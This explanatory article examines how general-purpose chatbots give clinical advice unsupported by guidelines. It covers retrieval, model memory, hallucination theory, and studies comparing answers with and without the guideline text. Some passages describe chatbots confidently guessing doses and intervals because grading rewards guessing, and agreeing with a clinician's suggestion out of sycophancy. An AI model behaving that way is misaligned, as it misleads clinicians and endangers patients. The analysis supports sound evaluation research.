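# Unsupported clinical advice from general-purpose chatbots: how it arises and how it is detected

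## What it means for clinical advice to be unsupported

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often answer clinical questions with specifics, such as a dose, a threshold or the number of months until the next blood test. Such advice is unsupported when the text someone checks it against neither states nor implies it. This definition doesn't depend on whether the advice is correct or would hurt a patient who followed it. For example, a chatbot may give the right interval between blood tests when the source doesn't support one, or repeat outdated advice that the source fully supports.

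Whether clinical advice counts as unsupported depends heavily on the text it is checked against, as a question about follow-up after weight-loss surgery shows. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 620 questions, the Real-POCQi set, that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool built for clinicians. They then had 149 practising US physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's picture of the rating screen shows a pair of answers about which laboratory tests to repeat every year after bariatric surgery, the family of stomach and bowel operations that treat severe obesity.

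Both answers attribute their schedules to the American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery (ASMBS), a US professional body. The schedule in Answer A is blood tests every three months in the first year, every six months in the second and once a year after that, regardless of the operation. The schedule in Answer B is nutrient tests every three to six months in the first year and once a year after that. A patient eighteen months out from surgery is due for tests under Answer A but not Answer B.

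The screen does not show which systems wrote the two answers, and either may be OpenEvidence's, so the pair illustrates a problem but is not evidence against any one product. Two in three raters saw the answers without citations, and the median time for a comparison was 127 seconds. To judge this pair without citations, a physician had to know the society's schedule already or look it up.

### How a chatbot comes to name a guideline

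A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. It produces an answer one word or word fragment at a time, choosing among the continuations that its training makes likely. Its model memory is whatever it can state without looking anything up. Papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters. This memory is not organized by source document, and a model can write that ASMBS guidelines recommend something without having any guideline text in its input.

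A chatbot is the application around the model. If it has web search, it can search for pages and add passages from them to the model's input alongside the question. Fetching the passages is called retrieval, and answering from the question and the passages together is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model still composes the answer in the same way, so one sentence can mix a retrieved fact with one learned in training without looking any different. Feng and colleagues turned on web search for all three general-purpose models.

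Feng and colleagues estimate that US physicians make tens of millions of clinical requests to AI tools each month. OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, alone receives more than a million questions a day from these physicians, and the pool of questions behind Real-POCQi held over seven million from a single week of June 2026. A million a day is about thirty million a month, so OpenEvidence receives a large part of the total. These figures don't show how many requests go to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but clinicians do use general-purpose products. Vishwanath and colleagues, whose 2026 evaluation favoured these products over specialised tools, took their questions from an enterprise ChatGPT instance, the version sold to organisations.

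### What a guideline contains, and how firmly

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which a medical body recommends care for a condition, usually with a grade for each recommendation. For example, *American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery Integrated Health Nutritional Guidelines* (Parrott, Frank and colleagues, 2017) covers vitamins and minerals after bariatric surgery. It is based on a detailed review of 402 articles and contains 92 recommendations, each graded from A to D.

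The letter grades come from a protocol of the American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists. *Clinical Practice Guidelines for the Perioperative Nutritional, Metabolic, and Nonsurgical Support* (Mechanick, Youdim and colleagues, 2013), a broader guideline that ASMBS sponsored jointly with two other societies, includes the protocol. Guideline writers first rate the evidence. Level 1 covers randomised controlled trials and their meta-analyses, level 2 covers non-randomised trials and cohort and case-control studies, and level 3 covers surveys, case series and the like. Level 4 covers theory, opinion, consensus and review, which the protocol classes as no evidence. By default, the best available level sets the grade, from A for level 1 to D for level 4. The writers may then raise or lower the grade for other reasons, but if fewer than two-thirds of them agree, the grade is D regardless of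 the evidence.

So a recommendation's letter grade is partly a judgement. The advice to stop smoking, preferably at least six weeks before surgery, rests on level 2 evidence, but the writers raised it to Grade A by consensus. The advice to lose weight before surgery has only Grade B, despite level 1 evidence, because the results were inconsistent. Low grades are common. The 2019 update of the joint guideline, *Clinical Practice Guidelines for the Perioperative Nutrition, Metabolic, and Nonsurgical Support*, by Mechanick, Apovian and colleagues, has 31 statements at Grade A, 42 at B, 72 at C and 101 at D.

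An answer that accurately reports a Grade D recommendation is as well supported as one that accurately reports a Grade A recommendation. But the reader learns how weak the evidence is only if the answer includes the grade, and neither bariatric answer does.

### Marking the two schedules

In a footnote, Parrott and colleagues define routine screening after surgery as a nutrient assessment every three to six months in the first year and every year after that, unless they specify otherwise. The table compares parts of both answers with their text.

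| Part of the answer | What Parrott and colleagues have | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A: every 3 months in the first year | Every 3–6 months; 3-monthly tests are an example for vitamin B12 in patients on drugs such as metformin | Partly supported |
| A: every 6 months in the second year | Annually after the first year | Contradicted |
| A: annually from the third year | Annually | Supported |
| A: the same for every operation | One default interval, but yearly zinc and copper tests only after gastric bypass or duodenal switch | Partly supported |
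| A: a lipid panel every year | Nothing on lipids | Unsupported |
| B: every 3–6 months in the first year | The same interval | Supported |
| B: annually thereafter | Annually | Supported |
| B: thiamine if there are risk factors such as vomiting | Screening for high-risk groups, among them all women | Partly supported |
| B: selenium after malabsorptive operations | No recommendation on selenium | Unsupported |

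Answer B gives the better schedule, which follows the footnote almost word for word. Its thiamine advice is weaker than it looks, because it mentions vomiting, poor intake and alcohol use but not that the society considers every woman high-risk. Answer A includes thiamine in everyone's yearly panel, which overstates the recommendation but would lead to testing more of the patients it covers. Answer A also ends by suggesting tests every three to six months during the first two years for some patients, which is hard to reconcile with the fixed schedule at its start.

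*Post-bariatric surgery lab tests* (Menser, Muniz Castro and colleagues, 2019) gives the same six-monthly schedule in nearly the same words, attributes it to ASMBS and cites the 2013 joint guideline. The wording is close enough to suggest that the system drew on this article or on something that copies it, although the rating screen has no record of what either system retrieved. An article on MDedge, a medical publisher's site, gives a similar schedule, with general blood tests such as a blood count and liver function at 1, 3, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months and yearly after that.

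The phrase "regardless of the type" is a poor match for the joint guideline cited for it, in which the interval between follow-up visits depends on the operation. The follow-up checklist of Mechanick and colleagues includes a chemistry panel and a blood count at every visit. For stable patients, visits are twelve months apart after a gastric band or sleeve gastrectomy, six to twelve months apart after a bypass, and six months apart after a duodenal switch. Testing every six months in the second year would therefore suit a patient with a duodenal switch, but it would be twice as frequent as the checklist's schedule for a patient with a sleeve.

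A claim can be judged "contradicted" or "unsupported" only against a specific document, and Answer A's "ASMBS guidelines" could refer to more than one. Parrott and colleagues left selenium out of their update, but the 2013 checklist includes it for bypass and duodenal switch patients with specific findings. The checklist also includes a lipid panel every 6–12 months, depending on risk and therapy. Both lines of the table would change if the 2013 checklist were used for the comparison.

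### Four comparison texts

People check chatbot answers against four kinds of text. The retrieved passages are what the search placed in the model's input. The cited source is the document that the answer links to or names. An attached quotation is text that the answer quotes as proof. The checker picks the fourth kind, a published guideline, whether or not the chatbot found it.

Suppose a chatbot claims that ASMBS recommends blood tests every six months in the second year. It retrieves the article by Menser and colleagues, copies the article's reference to the 2013 joint guideline as its own citation, and attaches a quotation that mentions only yearly tests. The documents are real, and the sequence of events is invented but plausible.

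| Comparison text | Document in this case | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | Menser and colleagues' introduction | Supported |
| Cited source | The follow-up checklist in the 2013 joint guideline | Partly supported: depends on the operation |
| Attached quotation | A phrase about annual tests | Unsupported |
| Published guideline | Parrott and colleagues' nutrient guideline | Contradicted, for nutrient tests |

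The same claim received four different verdicts, and none was mistaken, because each checker used a different standard. Checking a claim against the retrieved passages shows whether the model kept to its material, but misses any error in that material. The cited source matters most to a reader who clicks the link, but a model can write a sentence from memory and add the citation afterwards. A quotation takes seconds to read but leaves out the conditions stated around it.

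Clinicians usually care about the published guideline, but the choice of guideline can decide whether an answer counts as supported. In the surgeons' guideline, Parrott and colleagues recommend zinc and copper tests at least yearly after a gastric bypass. The Obesity Medicine Association's guidance, in Guideline Central's *OMA Guidelines Bundle*, recommends both tests "as clinically indicated". An answer that tells every bypass patient to have zinc measured once a year is supported by the surgeons' guideline but goes beyond the association's.

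The opposite failure can also occur, when the society's guideline fully supports a claim but the retrieved passages do not. For example, the search may return only a leaflet about diet, while the model correctly generates from its training the advice that iron tests become annual after the first year.

### Support and correctness

Advice can be supported or unsupported and, independently, correct or incorrect, which gives four combinations. In the examples below, advice is supported if the retrieved passage backs it and correct if it agrees with the guideline by Parrott and colleagues.

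| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The passage is the society's iron recommendation. The answer advises tests within 3 months of surgery, then every 3–6 months until month 12, then yearly. | The passage is from an older guideline. The answer gives 60 mg of zinc twice a day as the society's treatment for zinc deficiency. |
| Unsupported | The passage covers only who needs folate tests. The answer adds that more than 1 mg of folate a day can mask a vitamin B12 deficiency. | The passage covers only how often to test iron. The answer adds that a normal ferritin result rules out iron deficiency. |

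The zinc dose accurately repeats advice that the society no longer supports. Parrott and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any dose for correcting a deficiency and wrote that the earlier figure needed re-evaluation. The folate warning is sound, and they give it themselves, but it does not appear on the retrieved page. The level of ferritin, the protein that stores iron, changes with inflammation, and they advise against using it to diagnose a deficiency.

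Support is easier to judge than correctness, because it takes only a claim and a text to check it against. Correctness needs a standard, and the standard for monitoring is in dispute. Menser and colleagues looked at 397 patients over the first two years after surgery and found low vitamin B12 in about 1% of results, low copper in 1.5% and low vitamin A in 1.8%, compared with 25% for ferritin and 37% for vitamin D. They concluded that much of the routine testing may be redundant. Two years is a short window for that conclusion, as they partly concede. The liver stores enough vitamin B12 for about that long, according to Reytor-González, Frias-Toral and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing and Managing Pre- and Postoperative Micronutrient Deficiencies*, so a shortage may only show later. A testing interval can match the society's guideline exactly and still not be the best one for patients. Harm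 is a separate judgement, because an extra round of blood tests takes time and money, while a missed deficiency can damage nerves.

The usual word for a chatbot's errors, "hallucination", does not distinguish between these cells. Some writers use it for false statements, others for statements missing from the source material, and others for references that do not exist. An evaluator who counts false statements would flag the zinc dose and the ferritin rule, while one who counts statements missing from the passage would flag the folate warning and the ferritin rule. Both would report a hallucination rate of two in four from the same four answers, but the ferritin rule is the only answer both would flag.

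## How a chatbot answers a clinical question from memory

A chatbot with web search either runs a search before it answers or writes the answer from model memory alone. In many products, the model's output determines which happens. The developer describes the search tool in the model's input, and the model then generates either the first words of an answer or a short structured search request, which the application's software carries out. Users can often force a search with a button or an explicit instruction, and developers can switch the tool off or limit it to certain sites.

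The model therefore chooses whether to search before it has any source in its input, based on the question and the developer's instructions. Nothing at this point compares its memory with the current guideline. The model may answer a question about a familiar drug without searching, even if the recommendation changed last month.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example from outside medicine. In May 2025 they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the three searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title. We can't tell from one question how often chatbots skip a search they need. The guideline studies described below don't measure this rate for health questions either, because the researchers decided in advance whether the model had access to the guideline.

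### From a question to a number

Suppose a doctor asks when to repeat a potassium test after starting a new drug, and the chatbot answers without searching. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next, and the software picks one. Once the answer reads "Repeat potassium in", the next token almost has to begin a length of time. In this invented example, the model might give 45% to "one", 30% to "two" and 10% to "four". If the software picks "two", "weeks" is close to certain to follow. The next sentence may well attribute the interval to a guideline, because medical writing often cites one there.

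The 30% is the probability the model gives "two" as the next word, not the probability that a guideline recommends two weeks. The model calculates it without consulting any guideline. It could also have written that it had no source for an interval, but this was far more likely at the start of the sentence than after the word "in", when the wording already called for a number.

Chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can yield an interval of one week today and two weeks tomorrow. In *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, Roustan and Bastardot (2025) warn that answers to an identical question may vary considerably in content, and they advise clinicians to regenerate answers several times when testing a model. Developers can reduce the variation by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software picks the most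 probable token every time, which makes an unsupported interval more repeatable without adding any evidence for it.

Current language models generate each token using all the text in their input, so a patient's age at the top of a question can affect a dose several paragraphs later. Roustan and Bastardot are less reliable on this mechanism. They write that a model generates each token from the previous one, not the whole sequence. That description is closer to the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it.

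### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to both pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and post-training, in which developers adjust it to follow instructions and answer well. They first argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them in a test where half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can be used to sort these statements by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the test, less two correction terms. A model can learn to recognise and produce correct spelling because spelling follows patterns,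 but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

For facts without a pattern they derive a more specific bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, *N* is the number of training examples, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, is the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities depart from the training data at one threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

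If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound is weaker when there is little data. With 364 wrong dates per person and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% for a hundred million training examples but only 8% for a million. The errors need not fall on the facts that appear once, because a model may memorise those. The share of facts seen once is an estimate, going back to Alan Turing, of how many facts are missing from the training text, and the model has to make those up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala (2023), gave a similar bound but left out questions and the option of saying "I don't know".

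The bound does not apply well to intervals between blood tests. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, but a blood test may have only ten plausible intervals, nine of them wrong. The term 2/*m* is then 22 percentage points, more than the 20% it is subtracted from, so the formula guarantees nothing. It also assumes that the right answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, but testing intervals follow patterns because guideline writers reason from similar physiology and copy one another. The theorem helps explain why rarely repeated details go wrong, but it can't predict how often a chatbot will get a dose wrong.

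A chatbot can also get information wrong even when it appears often in the training data. Authors, journals and websites mention the same publications repeatedly, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of error. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles. A chatbot that names a well-known guideline from memory may therefore get its title or year wrong.

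### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it has learned too little to answer reliably. The second half of the argument is that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none, and the same holds for any guess with some chance of being right.

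In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten widely used tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so it ranks second on accuracy.

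They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 preprint). The table gives the expected score for an answer at three levels of confidence.

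| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 (error costs 1) | *t* = 0.75 (error costs 3) | *t* = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60% sure of "two weeks" should give the interval under ordinary grading and withhold it at *t* = 0.75.

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a safer system by adding a simple check to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points across the four models, but wrong answers fell more. In Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers dropped from about 28% of questions to 9%, while accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy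 would reject the check. When the questions stated the scoring rule, versions of the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested for wrong answers.

The same experiment showed how overconfident the models were. Without the check, and with penalties of 3 or 9 points stated in the question, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. A model that overrates its own answers will probably also skip searches it needs, although the experiment didn't test this.

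The scoring rule rewards correct answers whether or not a source supports them. A model that recalls the right interval and is 95% confident in it earns full marks at every threshold in the table, even though it has no text to support the answer. Better grading could make answers from memory correct more often, but a reader would still have no passage to check them against.

### Objections to the argument

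Kalai and colleagues prove that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but they do not measure how much of the guessing in real chatbots it causes. They argue that developers choose data, methods and models by test scores, so the incentive to guess carries over into the product. That is plausible, but their experiment with four models changed only the prompts and the scoring, without any retraining. A developer such as OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, can also penalise wrong answers in its own training, regardless of how public leaderboards score them.

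*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that grading encourages confident answers, and adds that the people who rate answers during post-training do too, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers train a reward model on these ratings, and the chatbot then learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Reforming benchmarks would not remove this pressure. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, also attributes chatbots' tendency to agree with the user to this stage of training. A doctor who asks "I should repeat this in two weeks, right?" may get a yes only because of this tendency.

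Researchers also disagree about whether such errors are inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 paper, counters that models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed table of answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The two positions are compatible, but such a program would lack nearly all the breadth that makes a chatbot useful. For a clinician, the practical question is how many useful answers a model must withhold to avoid a given number of false ones. The ten-point drop in Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy is one measurement of this tradeoff.

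Clinical answers also rarely fit the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". One answer may contain a dose, an interval, a warning and a referral, each with a different chance of being right and different consequences if wrong. Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme leaves out degrees of error and hedged wording, and that users rarely state a confidence threshold. They considered setting penalties by real-world harm but judged it impractical because harm depends on the problem, the use and the user.

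### Old editions, other countries and other patients

A fact can also be common in the training text but out of date. Pretraining ends at a cutoff date, so a model can't recall a guideline that appeared later. Even when the training text includes a newer edition, the old recommendation may appear more often because textbooks, lecture notes and websites have repeated it for years. The model learns from all of this text together, and a sentence about a dose often has nothing to show which edition the dose came from.

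*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model's training cutoff affects its advice on chronic hepatitis B. The World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guideline on 29 March 2024. On 3 and 4 April, the researchers gave five invented cases to GPT-4, which was almost certainly trained before the new edition came out. They wrote each case so that the two editions led to different advice.

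| Patient | 2015 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Girl of 14, significant liver scarring but no cirrhosis | Treatment on this ground only for adults with cirrhosis | Treat |
| Man of 36, 3,000 IU/mL of viral DNA, raised liver enzyme | Threshold of 20,000 IU/mL | Threshold of 2,000 IU/mL, so treat |
| Pregnant woman, no test for viral DNA or the e antigen available | No recommendation to treat | Consider preventive tenofovir |
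| Man of 46, osteoporosis and impaired kidneys | Entecavir, or tenofovir at a reduced dose | Entecavir or tenofovir alafenamide |
| Woman of 52, no laboratory test for viral DNA | Point-of-care test listed only as a research gap | Point-of-care test is an alternative |

GPT-4 answered each case twice, first from memory and then with the complete 2024 guideline attached as a PDF. Seven physicians judged whether the advice agreed with the 2024 guideline. Agreement rose from 18 of 35 ratings (51%) to 32 (91%). From memory, GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 edition, even though the questions used the 2024 title, which differs slightly from the old one. A reader who compared this advice with the 2015 edition could have found it well supported.

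The 51% covers only questions on which the editions differ, so it doesn't estimate how often GPT-4 was wrong about hepatitis B. Siepmann and colleagues left out the other questions because they can't show which edition the model relied on. The physicians also disagreed fairly often about whether an answer matched the guideline, with an agreement coefficient of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 gave both answers to a case in the same chat session, always answering from memory first, so the first answer may have influenced the second.

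The cases also show how advice for one group of patients can end up in an answer about another. A rule for adults would give the wrong advice for the 14-year-old. The advice for the pregnant woman depends on which tests her local clinic can run. Roustan and Bastardot raise the same problem for whole health systems, since a model may recommend care that suits the countries in its training data but not the one where the patient lives. They add that a chatbot may not ask for a missing detail that would change the plan.

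A model can mix up grades in the same way. Grade B normally describes the evidence behind a recommendation in the bariatric guidelines, but in the German guideline on oral cancer it means that doctors "should" do something, one step below "shall". A model may give a "Grade B" from one system the definition from the other.

### The same model with and without the guideline

If outdated text were the only problem, a model would do well on a guideline that had been public for years. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested this with the German guideline, which dates from March 2021. They asked five models 50 questions based on it, with and without a system that retrieved the five most relevant passages. In both conditions, they instructed the models to say when they were uncertain, but also to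 give specific recommendations with grades where possible.

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer from the guideline. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged any answer that contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or that made up specifics. The share of answers with these errors, which Vollmer and colleagues call content-level hallucination, fell from 42% to 4%.

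| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with retrieval | Hallucination from memory | Hallucination with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

Accuracy improved mainly in the three weaker models. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small and not statistically significant, perhaps partly because those models already scored near the top of the scale. The pattern was less clear on 25 further questions from the same guideline, where DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as Mistral, and GPT-5 gained a statistically significant 0.64. Strong models may still need the text, since even in the first set more than a quarter of GPT-5's answers from memory contained a flagged claim.

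The reliability of the 42% figure depends on the judge. In an earlier round, surgeons flagged only 1.3% of Mistral's answers from memory, compared with the judge's 36%. Vollmer and colleagues regard the two rounds as not directly comparable, and in a later round the judge and the surgeons flagged similar shares of the same answers. But the surgeons were not effectively blinded in either round. In the later round they could tell with 98.5% accuracy whether an answer had used the guideline, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge was unbiased. Length may also distort the comparison, because longer answers tend to make more claims and so have more chances to include a false one. Answers from memory averaged 484 words, compared with 264 for answers with retrieval. The reduction in hallucination remained large after adjusting for length.

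Vollmer and colleagues mainly measured correctness. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring support. The team built a system that retrieves text from 300 UK national guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and tested it on 70 questions with known answers. Their main measure, faithfulness, is the share of an answer's claims that follow from the source text, again as judged by an LLM. GPT-4.1 scored 0.596 from memory and 0.993 with retrieval, and o4-mini scored 0.348 and 0.995. Meditron3-8B, a small model trained for medicine, scored 0.430 from memory, so medical training alone did not solve the problem.

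A score of 0.596 means that about 40% of the claims had no support in the text, but some of them may have been true. With retrieval, the model had detailed instructions to add nothing beyond the passages, while without retrieval it had a short instruction to use only NICE guidelines. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stricter wording.

Lewis and colleagues also let Claude Sonnet 4 search the NICE website, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Its faithfulness rose from 0.589 to 0.883, compared with 0.991 when the purpose-built system supplied the passages. Searching the right website removed most of the unsupported claims, but more than one in ten claims were still unsupported. Errors made after a search have different causes from errors made from memory.

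Seven clinicians then rated the answers that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave with retrieval. On average, they marked one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers and three of o4-mini's as unsafe. Most of the unsafe answers invented nothing but left out something important, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening, so an answer can be fully supported and still unsafe. Because the clinicians never saw the answers the models gave from memory, the study can't show how much safer retrieval made the advice.

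GPT-4 is several generations behind, and GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the open models in the German study also have newer successors. The error rates of these older models should not be taken as those of a chatbot in use at the end of 2026. Newer models still have the cutoff problem, since every model has a date after which its memory contains no new guidelines.

The German study comes closest to a controlled experiment, because it changed only the retrieved text and kept the model and instructions the same. This is good evidence that the missing text caused many of the errors on that guideline. It is much weaker evidence about other specialties, although a 20-question pilot using a second German guideline, on a jaw disease, found a similar fall from 40% to 4%. Five cases on hepatitis B can show that a model relied on an old edition, but not how common this is across medicine.

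All three studies also took their questions from guidelines, so every question had an answer in the text. Doctors ask many questions that guidelines don't cover, and the best response to those may be to abstain. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly test whether their system would decline such questions.

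## How unsupported advice enters answers that follow a search

A search gives the model text to work from, but unsupported advice can still enter at each step between the question and the citation. Suppose a doctor asks when to repeat a potassium test after starting spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that can raise potassium. The model could omit the patient's kidney disease from its search query, and the search engine could rank a page about diet highly. If the passage taken from that page stops just before the table of intervals, the model could still recommend "one week" and link to the page.

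Retrieval helped a great deal in the studies that supplied the right guideline or limited the search to one publisher. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested it with a large mixed collection of text. They gave 200 questions to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients using an online consultation service, and half were practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts checked each stage by hand, making 80,502 annotations. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers, while medical students and graduates judged the passages and references. Both models date from 2024, so the error rates describe an older generation of chatbots.

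### Finding the passages

The collection held 23.9 million PubMed articles, Wikipedia, 18 textbooks, a set of teaching articles and 723,000 passages from guidelines. The retriever converted the question and every passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts cover similar topics, and returned the 16 passages closest to the question. But a passage can be similar in topic, or only in wording, without containing the answer. For "Is poison ivy contagious between people?" the retriever returned text about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy and a 1992 film, and Llama described the villain.

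The experts compared each passage with the question's must-have statements, the facts a complete answer must include. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of these statements, even partially. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and coverage is the share of must-have statements that at least one passage supports.

| Measure for the 16 passages | Patient questions | Exam questions | All |
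|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage of must-have statements | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The coverage figure matters most for unsupported advice. If the retrieved passages support only a third of what a complete answer needs, the model must leave out the rest or supply it from memory. A complete and correct answer would then consist mostly of statements that the passages don't support.

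Results were worse for exam questions, probably because their long case histories contain many details that lead the search to irrelevant material. Using only the top result would not have helped, since it was irrelevant for 63% of patient questions and 82% of exam questions. Kim and colleagues also tried two other retrievers on multiple-choice tests, and neither was consistently better.

A chatbot with web search uses a different search engine and can search again if the first results are poor. However, the model writes the queries itself, so its memory affects what it finds. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined how four recent models searched for answers to hard general-knowledge questions. The models mostly looked for support for their own hypotheses and seldom followed leads from the pages they retrieved. In the same way, a model whose memory favours "two weeks" could search for "repeat potassium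 two weeks spironolactone" and find pages that give the same interval.

Further searching may also add nothing. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes runs in which reworded queries kept returning the same passages, and others in which every search covered the same part of a question and missed the rest. A doctor who asks when to test potassium and at what level to stop a drug may get an answer with evidence only for when to test.

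Even when the search finds the right page, the model may not read it. Search tools usually return titles and short previews, and the model has to request the full page. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested two models with search on questions that contained wrong hints. Qwen3.5 gave the hinted answer ten times. In eight of those runs the search had returned the page with the right answer, but the model opened it in only three. The other model, Nemotron, gave the hinted answer 21 times and retrieved the right page in none of those runs.

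*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) gives a rough idea of how errors divide among the steps. The researchers sorted one system's wrong answers to medical exam questions by their main cause:

| Main cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| No relevant page among the top 100 | 36% |
| A filter dropped a relevant page | 20% |
| A later query drifted off topic | 15% |
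| The model had a relevant page but misinterpreted it | 30% |

About 70% of the errors arose while the system was looking for evidence. A single rater sorted the errors. The system worked from images of pages, so a text-based chatbot may have a different mix of errors.

### Choosing among the passages

Kim and colleagues next looked at which passages the answers cited. Precision at this stage is the share of cited passages that are relevant. Recall is the share of the available relevant passages that the answer cites. For example, if a search returns four relevant passages and an answer cites two of them along with three irrelevant ones, precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/4.

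| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| References per answer | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| … to relevant passages | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| … to irrelevant passages | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| … to anything else | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Precision | 41% | 43% |
| Recall | 49% | 28% |

GPT-4o and Llama both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, though their precision was roughly twice the 22% or so expected from picking passages at random. GPT-4o missed about half of the relevant passages, and Llama missed nearly three-quarters.

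The 41% precision is the share of citations that the experts judged relevant to the must-have statements, not the share that supported their sentences. A passage that fully supported a side remark could still count as irrelevant, and a sentence that cites a relevant passage may add a dose that the passage doesn't contain.

Newer models do better when the task is narrower. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), six models checked medical claims against supplied evidence and referred to all the relevant passages in 78% to 96% of cases. Those models were given a specific claim to check, but a chatbot also has to decide what to claim. On the open-ended searches in *LiveBrowseComp*, the four models used supporting evidence within three rounds of retrieving it only 25% to 32% of the time.

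### Turning passages into advice

Answers were slightly worse with retrieval in the study by Kim and colleagues. The share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, a drop of 12 answers on 200 questions, and Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Chance may explain some of GPT-4o's drop because the software picked words partly at random. The annotators also agreed only moderately about which statements were factual (a coefficient of 0.51).

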